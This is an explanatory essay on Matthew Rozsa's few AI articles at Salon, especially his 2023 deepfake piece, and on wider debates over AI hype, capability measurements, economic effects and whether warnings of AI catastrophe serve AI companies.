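# Matthew Rozsa at Salon on AI hype and AI risk

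## Rozsa's AI articles and what they say

Matthew Rozsa is a journalist who was a staff writer at the online magazine Salon from 2016 through 2025. He wrote mostly about politics, science and climate change, and only occasionally about artificial intelligence (AI). His few AI articles appeared during a dispute about the industry. Critics argue that AI companies exaggerate what their systems can do, and some add that public warnings of an AI catastrophe help those companies by making their products look powerful. No article known to be Rozsa's makes either argument. Only one of his AI articles can be read in full. It is about deepfakes, which are video, images or audio made or altered with AI to show people doing or saying things they did not.

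Rozsa trained as a historian, with a bachelor's degree from Bard College and a master's from Rutgers-Newark. Salon's *Matthew Rozsa*, his biography on the magazine's site, describes him as now a science journalist who mainly covers climate. In 2022 the Metcalf Institute at the University of Rhode Island awarded him a science journalism fellowship. Its profile of him, Metcalf Institute's *Matthew Rozsa* (2022), mentions a history feature he published every two weeks and his use of history to give context to climate stories. Page 78 of the article list on Salon's *Matthew Rozsa* has fifteen items, on subjects such as Covid-19 vaccines, dinosaurs, sea sponges and a neutron star, and none on AI. If the other pages are similar, he published more than a thousand pieces, and AI seems to have taken up very little of his time.

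AI hype means claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence for them. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, sets a fairly high standard for that evidence. Well-designed, reproducible research must back the claim, the result must hold outside the original experiment, and the wording must be precise. A developer who announces that a model understands language, when it has only scored well on a multiple-choice test, does not meet the requirement for precise wording.

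Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the full range of mental tasks, though Thais notes that scientists have not agreed on a definition. Superintelligence is a system far more capable than people at nearly all of those tasks. In Salon's *ChatGPT isn’t sentient. Could we build a chatbot that is?* (2023), the data scientist Chirag Shah ranked both above narrow AI, of which chess programs are a familiar example.

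Doom talk means public warnings that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, whether or not the warnings are right. Michigan Public (2025) reported the view of Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. The same report noted that the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, had signed a 2023 statement acknowledging a risk of extinction from AI. People ask about the motives behind such warnings in large part because some come from inside the industry.

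### Which articles are his

Three pages of Salon's artificial intelligence topic listing, covering about late 2018 to April 2023, contain 67 different articles, two of them by Rozsa. "Trump wants artificial intelligence" appears on the earliest page and "Deepfakes leading to social problems" on the latest.

Only the Trump article's headline and its place in the list are available. It probably dates from the first months of 2019, because it appears directly above an item on the top patent recipient of 2018 and a few places below one on Google closing its AI ethics council, which happened in April 2019. President Trump's February 2019 executive order on AI may have prompted the article. The headline, which is about what Trump wanted, doesn't show whether Rozsa thought the plan was sensible, whom he interviewed, or whether he doubted any claim about the technology, so it can't count as evidence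 either way.

The deepfake article is easier to identify, even though its full headline differs from the one in the list. The top of the page has "Staff Writer" in place of a name, which may help explain why searches for Rozsa's name find so little. But the foot of the page has "By Matthew Rozsa", the photograph matches the one in the list, and the author describes an attack on himself.

Troy Farah, not Rozsa, probably conducted the Shah interview. Its byline is "National Affairs Editor", but it appears to be the piece that Salon listed under Farah's name as "Where is the AI arms race leading us?" The interview appeared on 19 March 2023, four weeks before the deepfake article. In it, Shah dismisses talk of existing AGI as hype and denies that AI will destroy humanity, which is much closer to the dispute than anything in Rozsa's article. The skeptical articles listed around Rozsa's, such as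 "The ChatGPT grift", are mostly by Gary N. Smith and Jeffrey Lee Funk, and the one about whether a super AI will kill us all is by Émile P. Torres.

These lists don't cover Rozsa's last two and a half years at Salon, when AI was constantly in the news, so he may have written later articles about it. In December 2024 he wrote a loosely related piece asking whether preserved brain data could bring people back to life. According to the summary on liveforever.club's *Matthew Rozsa* page, the issue is whether the revived person would be genuine or a replica. The piece deals with a speculative promise about technology and minds but isn't obviously about AI, and the summary doesn't include his answer.

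### The deepfake article

Rozsa's *Deepfake videos are so convincing*, published on 15 April 2023, accepts the claim that software for faking a person's face and voice has become good enough, and easy enough to use, to threaten both politics and private reputations. He lists prominent targets, including Donald Trump, Pope Francis and Elon Musk. The example he finds most ominous is a fake of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that was meant to persuade Ukrainians their military had surrendered to Russia. Such work once took an intelligence agency or a Hollywood digital artist, but by 2023, he writes, even a "marginally computer-savvy person" could do a passable job with off-the-shelf tools.

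On 28 February 2023 Scott Adams, the cartoonist behind "Dilbert", tweeted an anonymously made deepfake in which Rozsa appeared to promote the great replacement theory, an antisemitic conspiracy theory about Jews plotting to destroy the white race through integration. Rozsa says that more than 50,000 of Adams's followers saw the clip before Twitter took it down, and that some of his own closest friends at first believed it was authentic. His friends' reaction is good evidence that a fake can fool people who know the victim's face well. The incident is weaker support for his forecast that everyone will soon be at great risk of the same thing, because a political journalist is a likelier target than most people and he doesn't say how many of the viewers believed the clip.

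Rozsa interviewed Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, by email about how deepfakes are made. Lyu explained that deepfakers first gather material on the target. For a celebrity, this means thousands of images or clips with different angles, lighting and expressions. They feed these to a deep neural network, a computer model that learns the key features of a face and can then generate convincing new footage of it. More data gives better output. In a face swap, the software generates the target's face and fits it over somebody else's in an authentic video, matching position, angle and lighting. In lip-syncing, it alters the target's mouth movements and voice so that the target seems to speak the faker's words. Somebody may still have to blend the edges and correct the colour afterwards.

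Newer tools for imitating a voice or making a short video out of pictures need far less material than the thousands of images that an amateur would struggle to collect. Sam Gregory, the executive director of the human rights group WITNESS, said a single image or one short audio clip is sometimes enough, which makes it more plausible that almost anybody can do this. Gregory counted lip-sync dubbing and "puppetry", in which the user animates a human-looking avatar, among the most accessible techniques. Full face swaps in real-life scenes depend, in Rozsa's account, on generative adversarial networks, pairs of neural networks that compete to perfect the result. Gregory thought these swaps were still hard to do well and unlikely to appear as deceptive videos in, for example, local politics, but expected that to change.

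The expert testimony supports a narrower claim than the one in the headline, namely that only some kinds of deepfake were easy to make in April 2023. The fake of Rozsa seems to have been one of the easy kind, since it carried the faint watermark of D-ID, a video-generation platform.

Rozsa's third expert, the author and synthetic-media specialist Shawn DuBravac, said that most people can't reliably detect a reasonably competent deepfake. DuBravac therefore advised viewers first to trace a video to its origin or find several sources that confirm it, and to be wary of believing a clip because it fits what they already think. Visual signs come second, such as a mouth out of time with the words or a head that blends poorly into the background. In AI-generated images, Gregory would look for distorted hands, waxy skin, impossible shadows and reflections, and wrong lettering or logos. Rozsa adds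 a verbal clue from his own case, in which the fake Rozsa called a Jewish place of worship a "church".

Gregory also warned that such clues stop working. People used to think deepfakes didn't blink, and then deepfakes began to blink. In 2026, the list is best read as a record of what the tools got wrong in 2023.

The headline refers to a political threat, but apart from the Zelenskyy video and the famous targets, Rozsa writes little about politics and nothing about how a fake might swing an election. Lyu gives the most concrete account of harm at the end of the article, using the example of revenge pornography, in which somebody puts a victim's face on the body of an actor in an explicit video and shares the result without consent. The victims are usually women, often former wives or partners, and Lyu mentions emotional distress, ruined reputations and legal consequences. This was already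 happening in 2023 and does not depend on AGI or on any forecast of it.

Rozsa comes closest to questioning a technological promise in half a sentence, where he says in his own voice that online tools for detecting deepfakes are "notoriously unreliable", and so journalists must do the leg work. He doesn't name a product or company, or quote an advertised claim that the tools fail to meet.

Gregory was more pointed, telling Rozsa that viewers shouldn't have to stare at pixels. He said the companies that develop the technology and the platforms that distribute the results should watermark synthetic content and build ways to trace it. Rozsa covers this argument at length and doesn't contest it, but the argument is Gregory's, and it concerns what companies owe the public, not whether they oversell their products. DuBravac imagined that platforms would eventually make users confirm they have a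 legal right to the footage they manipulate. Rozsa reports this as speculation and doesn't pursue it. Throughout, he asks specialists how things work, relays their answers at length and seldom pushes back.

Rozsa doesn't discuss superintelligence, extinction or the motives behind doom talk in the article. If anything, he does the opposite of what a critic of hype would do, because he wants readers to see that the technology is more capable and more readily available than they suppose. A person can consistently believe both that companies oversell their chatbots and that cheap video fakes ruin lives, since the fakes require only tools that already exist. Rozsa doesn't combine these views, though, and the article alone gives no grounds for calling him a critic of AI hype.

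### Salon's closure and the record

Anyone looking for more has to use the archive of a defunct magazine. On 5 November 2026, Salon (2026) announced that it was ceasing publication after 31 years because its publishing model was "no longer sustainable". *Salon, Pioneering Digital News Website, Shutters After 31 Years* (Lindsay, 2026) dates the launch to 20 November 1995. The Associated Press article *Online magazine Salon, an early staple of internet discourse* (Anthony and Noveck, 2026) reported that the closure affected 19 full-time employees and that Salon had no immediate plans to take its old articles offline.

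Nobody outside the company knows how long that will last. *Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, points out that a website can vanish when its owner stops paying for the hosting or the domain. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, holds copies of more than 250,000 Salon articles in its Wayback Machine. A week after the announcement, it opened Salon Explorer, an experimental search page where readers can filter the articles by writer and year and search the full text by keyword.

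The topic lists above barely cover 2023 to 2025, the useful years for Rozsa. A keyword search for "OpenAI" or "extinction" might also find passages on AI in articles about other subjects, which an editor would have had no reason to file under AI. The count of two AI articles is therefore a minimum, and the text of the Trump article is the first thing to look for.

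## Do AI companies exaggerate what AI can do?

Rozsa's known articles barely address this question, apart from his passing remark about deepfake detection tools. Two other Salon contributors, the economist Gary N. Smith and the retired professor Jeffrey Lee Funk, argued repeatedly in early 2023 that the industry was exaggerating what AI can do.

AI companies make promises about what AI can do, when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, and what AI will do for the economy. Smith and Funk attacked all three more or less together, but the evidence since then differs considerably from one kind of promise to another. They were badly wrong about some things and, so far, right about others.

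### The skeptics' case in 2023

Smith and Funk set out their main argument in Salon's *AI chatbots learned to write before they could learn to think* (2023). A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from vast amounts of text which words tend to follow which. They argued that it doesn't know what the words mean, so it has no common sense and can't tell a true sentence from a false one. When they asked GPT-3, a model from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, whether a spoon or a turtle is faster, its answer was the spoon. It also produced an article on the health benefits of eating a pound of M&Ms a day, citing studies that, as far as they could tell, don't exist.

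Erwin Mayer, an investment manager, had suggested having the model list sources that could confirm each of its assertions, check the assertions against them, and rewrite any that failed. Smith and Funk replied that a model able to check facts wouldn't produce falsehoods to begin with, and that linking it to the internet was a dead end because it had already been trained on the internet. This reply was weak even in 2023. People make mistakes in a first draft and then correct them using a reference book, and the spoon answer doesn't show that a program can't do the same. Chatbots now routinely search the web, so the idea wasn't a dead end, although they still make mistakes.

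Some critics thought the pair had conceded too much. A Salon headline said chatbots can write but can't think, and the journalism institute Poynter (2023) published a complaint that even "write" overstates what ChatGPT does.

In Salon's *AI chatbots are having their “tulip mania” moment* (2023), Smith and Funk discussed a recent 8% fall in Google's share price, a loss of about $100 billion, after its chatbot made a mistake about a space telescope in a public demonstration. They took the fall as a sign that investors were obsessed with something they didn't understand. They also listed earlier failed predictions that IBM's Watson would revolutionize health care, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and that cars would drive themselves between Los Angeles and New York by 2017. They added that training on more text wouldn't fix chatbots, because the problem was that chatbots don't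 know what words mean.

A third article, which Mind Matters' *Dear Silicon Valley* (2023) credits to the same two authors, discussed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In 2021 Altman predicted that programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and work on assembly lines within a decade. In the decades after that, he predicted, they would do almost everything, including making scientific discoveries. Smith and Funk responded in Salon (2023) that productivity growth had been slowing while such forecasts multiplied.

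Smith and Funk also discussed an experiment in which two MIT graduate students gave 444 professionals short business writing tasks. ChatGPT cut the time by 0.8 standard deviations and raised quality by 0.4. Smith and Funk praised the method but thought the assignments were boilerplate, and they pointed out that two weeks later two-thirds of the participants weren't using ChatGPT at work. Their point about later use is the best argument in the three articles, because it concerns what people do with the tool and doesn't depend on a theory of meaning.

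Chirag Shah, the data scientist who dismissed claims that AGI already exists as hype, told Salon why people believe such claims. Until recently, humans had held conversations only with other humans, so a program that speaks fluently seems to have general intelligence and gains the trust people normally reserve for one another. For the same reason, Shah thought the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to it, was no longer useful. Chatbots could pass it easily, and passing wouldn't show whether they were intelligent, let alone sentient. But he also wondered whether the labels matter, since people care about the outcome. If he is right, people can judge the companies' promises by results without deciding whether the programs understand anything.

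### What AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of progress. Its staff time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon at up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour. They found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

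A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time, by definition, on tasks that take a human that long, so the figure doesn't mean that anyone can safely leave it alone with three days' work. The figure is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, some of which are estimates because no human finished the task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that holds for the newest models, the 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. The same error would also shift the 2025 figure, so the growth would remain.

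Even people who work on these measurements have trouble predicting them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. The November figure is close to her original guess, but METR had added harder tasks by then, so it's hard to tell whether her original forecast or her revised view was more accurate.

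Mathematical results can be checked directly, without relying on estimates or a company's word. The 1939 Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move points in space using formulas that only add and multiply coordinates. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if that number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, people working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

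Gebru and Bender, in *「超知能」近づく？*, an essay for the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, argue that the mathematical results AI companies showed off in 2026 were less novel than they looked. That may be fair for some of the results, but it describes the Jacobian result poorly, because mathematicians had looked for a proof or a counterexample for more than eighty years and found neither.

Smith and Funk's claim that these systems are "devoid of all common sense, wisdom, and logical reasoning" has therefore proved wrong, at least about reasoning. They inferred it from the premise that the models don't know what words mean. Either that premise is false or a system can reason without knowing what words mean, and the industry's promises about capability don't depend on which is true. Altman was too cautious when he put scientific discovery decades away. Smith and Funk's narrower claim, that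 training on more text wouldn't make the models reliable, has held up better. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the gains in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training rewards the attempts that succeed.

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so skeptics still have a case about other kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a recent speed-up on three measures, all mostly about programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way. METR's update included tasks that call for judgment. Its researchers had models design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reported that METR staff considered none of them useful. The models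 also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's own research is a good test of one of its promises. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in the first part of *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" on time. It used the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later OpenAI published figures on how its agents do in practice. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of models after training.

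Both announcements can be true, because a system may complete some tasks that take several days when it has direction, and still fail most tasks that take an afternoon when left alone. But the definition of an intern sets no required success rate or limit on help, so the September announcement looks generous by Thais's requirement that wording be precise. In fairness, OpenAI itself released the less flattering numbers, in the November part of its *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier".

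*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used the same figures to argue that benchmarks mislead. Naam calculated that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons forecasters derive from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than those OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. This shows that a buyer who takes a 27-hour horizon to describe ordinary office work will be disappointed, but it doesn't show that METR measured anything wrongly, because the comparison is between extrapolations and messy real tasks.

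### When AGI will arrive

Altman wrote in February 2025 that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AGI could come as early as 2026. Barfield (2025) reported for the news agency AFP, in *Startups and academics clash*, that many researchers regarded such claims as marketing spin. Kristian Kersting, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, said the companies had made big investments that have to pay off, and thought computers would take a long time to match human intelligence, if they ever did. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that merely enlarging language models would not lead to human-level AI.

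Barfield also cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. This supports the charge of spin less than it seems to, because the respondents were judging a method, and companies can change methods. A researcher could agree with the majority and still expect AGI within a few years by another route.

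Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge University, gave Barfield a more charitable explanation of why companies and academics differ so much. He said that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies that use them. If so, company leaders may believe their own forecasts, but those forecasts could still be hype if they go beyond the evidence.

AGI hasn't arrived, and the results on judgment show one place where models fall short of people. Amodei's earliest date, 2026, has less than four weeks left. He said only that AGI "could" come by then, which is hard to refute and, for the same reason, not very informative. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is more definite.

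Forecasts of superintelligence often assume that AI will speed up AI research, and outsiders can't fully check how far this has gone. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the company. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, so the estimate deserves some weight. Still, readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it. Neither the skeptics' claim that AGI is far off nor the companies' claims that it is near have been tested.

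### What AI will do for the economy

The evidence supports the skeptics most strongly here. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much the data center boom has raised US GDP so far. He found that construction and equipment had raised it by only about 0.3%. Spending above the earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices, the boom has raised GDP by about 0.6%.

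These estimates cover the effects of spending on AI and leave out any gain from using it. Furman believes that AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on jobs, and thought that the recent pickup in productivity probably had causes that predate generative AI. Most firms, they noted, use AI lightly or not at all, which recalls the MIT participants who went back to work without ChatGPT.

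In July 2026, Furman guessed that perhaps a tenth of firms had worked out how to use AI and were gaining a lot from it, and he expected others to follow (Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). His preferred forecast is that annual productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, well short of the 10% that some in Silicon Valley imagine. Output per hour would take 28 years to double at 2.5% growth, compared with a little over seven at 10%. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more pessimistic and told Feng that there had been no AI miracle.

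Mihov also supported one of Smith and Funk's examples, saying that hospitals need more radiologists than before because AI lets each of them get through far more scans. Their example of driverless cars is weaker now, since robotaxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, though years later than enthusiasts had promised.

The comparison with tulips remains untested. By Furman's count, the value of seven companies at the center of the AI boom has more than tripled since ChatGPT's launch, while the rest of the US market has risen by about half. Anyone who sold in February 2023 on Smith and Funk's advice missed most of those gains, but the gains don't rule out a bubble, since prices also rise in a bubble before it bursts. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) says data centers could require investment of 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, increasingly financed by forms of debt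 that hide the real risk. Using a simulation, Furman estimates that if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which would fall well short of a recession. He warns that this estimate comes from a single model.

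## Does talk of AI catastrophe serve AI companies?

In the articles that can be read in full, Rozsa does not argue that talk of AI catastrophe helps AI companies by making their products seem powerful, attracting money or letting them shape regulation. He also does not report anyone else making that argument.

Rozsa wrote two such articles: the deepfake piece and Salon's *Is DeepSeek really better for the environment than ChatGPT and Gemini?*, which appeared on 30 January 2025, after the period that the topic lists cover. The second article's page also has "Staff Writer" in place of a name, but a list of his work for Salon includes it. It is the only one about AI among roughly fifty articles from those ten weeks.

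The DeepSeek article contains a similar argument about a different industry. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reportedly ran its chatbot at a fraction of ChatGPT's cost. Julie McNamara of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Rozsa that fossil fuel companies were using AI's expected demand for electricity to justify new gas-fired power plants and get around climate and public health standards. She thought DeepSeek's arrival should prompt regulators to question the forecasts of that demand. Her point is about fossil fuel companies, so it doesn't explain why anyone warns of extinction, but it shows that Rozsa was willing to report who profits from a claim about AI.

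Rozsa was less alert to commercial interests elsewhere in the article. He cited a marketing executive at the chipmaker MediaTek who said that DeepSeek offered hope of reducing AI's environmental impact, and he added that some queries might move from data centers to phones. He didn't mention that MediaTek sells phone chips.

### How a warning could pay

Other people writing or speaking in Salon did discuss who gains from talk of powerful AI, and their remarks can be combined into one argument. Anyone who warns that a product could end humanity also implies that it is, or soon will be, extraordinarily powerful. Investors pay for that power, since a machine able to take over the world could presumably also do many people's jobs. And if the danger is real, somebody has to manage it, so the companies that raised the alarm can present themselves as the responsible developers, or as advisers to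 the governments writing the rules.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, told Salon's Russell Payne that the more talk there is of superintelligence, "the more of a boost these companies get" in raising funds, gaining status and convincing others, according to MIT News. But he was speaking about superintelligence, not extinction, and a company could get the same boost by promising that superintelligence will cure cancer. He may object to exaggeration in general. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, described him as frustrated by the AI debate and quoted him as saying that "there is a tendency to escalate everything".

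Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and technology activist, explained why companies need such talk in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, a June 2026 interview about his book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. A share is a claim on a company's future earnings, so a company that saturates its market and stops growing loses much of its value. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year and a company pays out all its profit. If they expect profit to stay flat, the company is worth ten times next year's profit. If they expect profit to grow 6% a year forever, it is worth 25 times next year's profit. Executives paid in shares therefore have a strong reason to tell stories about growth, and Doctorow thinks AI is the biggest such story the technology industry has told.

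He then faulted critics who call AI uniquely immoral for treating it as an extraordinary technology, because, he said, "its extraordinariness is foundational to the investment bubble". He imagined Altman and Amodei asking investors in the Gulf states for money that could otherwise rebuild a gas terminal, and citing their critics as proof that they were doing something extraordinary. He thought Facebook's critics had made the same mistake by saying the company could control minds with data, since advertisers would pay extra for mind control.

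In Doctorow's account, a sincere critic with no stake in a company can still do its marketing, so evidence of critics' sincerity doesn't answer him. But he has no example of an investor who was persuaded this way. His remedy is also doubtful. He wants people to describe AI as a normal technology, much like a set of plugins for a word processor, but that description is hard to reconcile with systems that help settle decades-old mathematical problems. Critics shouldn't deny a real capability merely because confirming it would please a salesman.

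James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, was more concerned with power than with money. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes his essay for the magazine *Noema*, in which he notes that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. He argues that once the public accepts that AGI is inevitable, people stop asking whether anyone should build it and concede that a small group of technologists will determine the future.

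### The doomers who helped to start the race

In June 2024 Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies human extinction, argued at greater length in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* that nobody has done more to speed up the race to AGI than the people who say they fear it.

One example is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who calls AGI by far the biggest risk of this century. He invested early in DeepMind and later contributed $25 million to Anthropic and led a $124 million funding round that helped it get started. Another is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an international treaty to halt AGI research, enforced by airstrikes on data centers if necessary. He also co-founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on advanced AI. After speaking there in 2010, Demis Hassabis went to the investor Peter Thiel's mansion and asked for money to start DeepMind.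 Thiel gave him $1.85 million.

Torres's explanation is that many doomers expect somebody to build AGI eventually and trust themselves to do it more safely than anyone else. Some of them then ask governments to follow their advice. Torres compares this to drilling a hole in a boat and declaring that the only way to avoid drowning is "to make me captain".

This is a good argument about influence. Tallinn had recently joined a United Nations advisory body on AI, and governments have reason to prefer advisers who haven't funded the companies they may regulate. It would be a poor argument that the warnings are marketing, but Torres doesn't use it that way. Torres's explanation works only if the doomers believe what they say. Torres also accepts that the race to AGI is dangerous, and earlier wrote a Salon article headlined "Will a super AI kill us all? Maybe".

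Yudkowsky's blog posts convinced Tallinn that AGI could threaten humanity's existence, and Tallinn later helped fund Anthropic, which promised to take that threat seriously. If fear was part of his reason, then talk of AI catastrophe did bring Anthropic money, but from someone who believed the warnings.

### Why a profitable warning can still be true

A statement published in the spring of 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, best fits the company-interest argument. It called for taking "the risk of extinction from AI" as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. According to *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025), its hundreds of signatories included Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. ChatGPT was only a few months old. The three competitors had signed a claim that made all their products sound momentous, and signing didn't oblige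 any of them to change what they were building.

But some of them had been saying such things for years. Torres quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, calling AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, and Altman writing in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Neither had a chatbot to sell at the time, which is some evidence that they were sincere, though it doesn't rule out self-interest. Legg's company was a year old and needed backers, and Tallinn, who shared his fears, invested in it that year. Altman was about to co-found OpenAI when he wrote his warning.

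Whether a company profits from a warning doesn't determine whether the warning is true. A firm that sells flood barriers profits from forecasts of flooding, but its customers would still be foolish to ignore the risk. A speaker's financial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from someone who doesn't share it.

David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor who helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. People who work on AI safety aren't disinterested, since their reputations and careers depend partly on the danger being real. But their interests often conflict with those of the companies. Yudkowsky's treaty, for example, would close the data centers the companies need most.

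Skeptics have incentives too. Doctorow was promoting a book, and Torres's author note advertised one. AI companies can also profit from reassurance, because customers are more likely to buy a product that sounds safe and legislators are less likely to restrict it. Torres describes a camp of "accelerationists" who promise that AGI will bring utopia, want more money for AI companies and regard regulation as a harmful delay. If companies can profit both from predicting disaster and from dismissing it, a profit motive doesn't show which message is insincere.

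The company-interest argument therefore has to assume that companies gain more by predicting disaster than by boasting. They might, because admitting that a product is dangerous sounds more candid than advertising it and lets a company present itself as the careful one. But the admission can also hurt the company. The introduction to Salon's interview with Doctorow cites a Pew poll in which 16% of Americans expected AI to be good for society and 40% expected it to be bad. Job losses and data centers probably explain much of that, but predictions of extinction are unlikely to have helped. Opponents can also quote a chief executive's warnings in a lawsuit or in support of a strict new law.

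A reputation for power can also hurt a company. Salon's interviewer told Doctorow that Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, was in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI and was describing such companies' technology as powerful enough to be a national security risk. Talk of catastrophe didn't start that dispute, but the dispute shows that officials, as well as investors, respond when a company seems powerful. Neither Torres nor Doctorow weighs these drawbacks against the benefits.

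Calls for regulation are especially hard to interpret, since a rule that costs the whole industry money may still help one company against another. In early 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, and four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI. He may have feared what the labs were building, but a pause would also have given a new competitor time to catch up, so his signature is weak evidence of either motive.

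### The Anthropic warning of September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning about the dangers of AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), endorsed the warning. Anthropic was weeks away from offering shares to the public, and some people called the episode fear marketing.

The timing makes the charge somewhat plausible. Prospective investors had to guess how much the company would eventually earn, and a warning from insiders that its technology might become overwhelmingly powerful could raise their guesses. Current and former employees who own shares gain when the price rises.

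But it would have been a risky time to run such a campaign. US securities law limits how a company may promote its shares before an offering, so companies normally want their staff to say less in those weeks. A public departure over safety could also make buyers wonder whether other researchers would leave or the government would step in. People usually give something up when they resign, which makes it more likely that Coxon was sincere. Hubinger took a different kind of risk by endorsing the warning while still working at the company. Torres's question about why people who fear the race to AGI keep taking part in it also applies to Hubinger. The answer may again be that they expect others to build AGI less carefully.

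A marketing message should leave different evidence from a sincere warning. If the warning was marketing, somebody at Anthropic probably planned or approved it, directed it at investors or customers, and would have dropped it once it began to hurt sales. People who believe a warning repeat it in private, keep making it when it costs them money, and support rules that would bind their own employer as well as its rivals. Internal messages from the weeks before Coxon left would therefore be far more informative than the share price, because investors may react the same way to a sincere warning as to a cynical one.

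A February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders can also help show that the fear is genuine among people who work on the problem. But people seldom become leaders in AI safety unless they already think AI is dangerous, so their answers can't show how common the fear is among AI researchers in general. The survey also can't show whether the fear is justified.

### Doubting the promises and fearing the harm

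Rozsa wrote about dangers much less dramatic than extinction. Someone can think AI companies exaggerate and still consistently fear any harm that doesn't depend on the abilities they doubt. Deepfakes are the clearest example. Warnings about AI also don't have to be apocalyptic. Sam Gregory, one of the experts in Rozsa's Salon article on deepfakes, had spent five years running an initiative called "Prepare, Don't Panic".

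Some harms come from the pursuit of superintelligence, whether or not anyone achieves it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to the eccentric way a small group of companies is pursuing AI progress, and thinks a different approach would do less collateral damage. The gas plants in Rozsa's DeepSeek article are a good example. Once utilities have built them to supply data centers, the plants will emit carbon dioxide when they run, even if the chatbots turn out to be disappointing.

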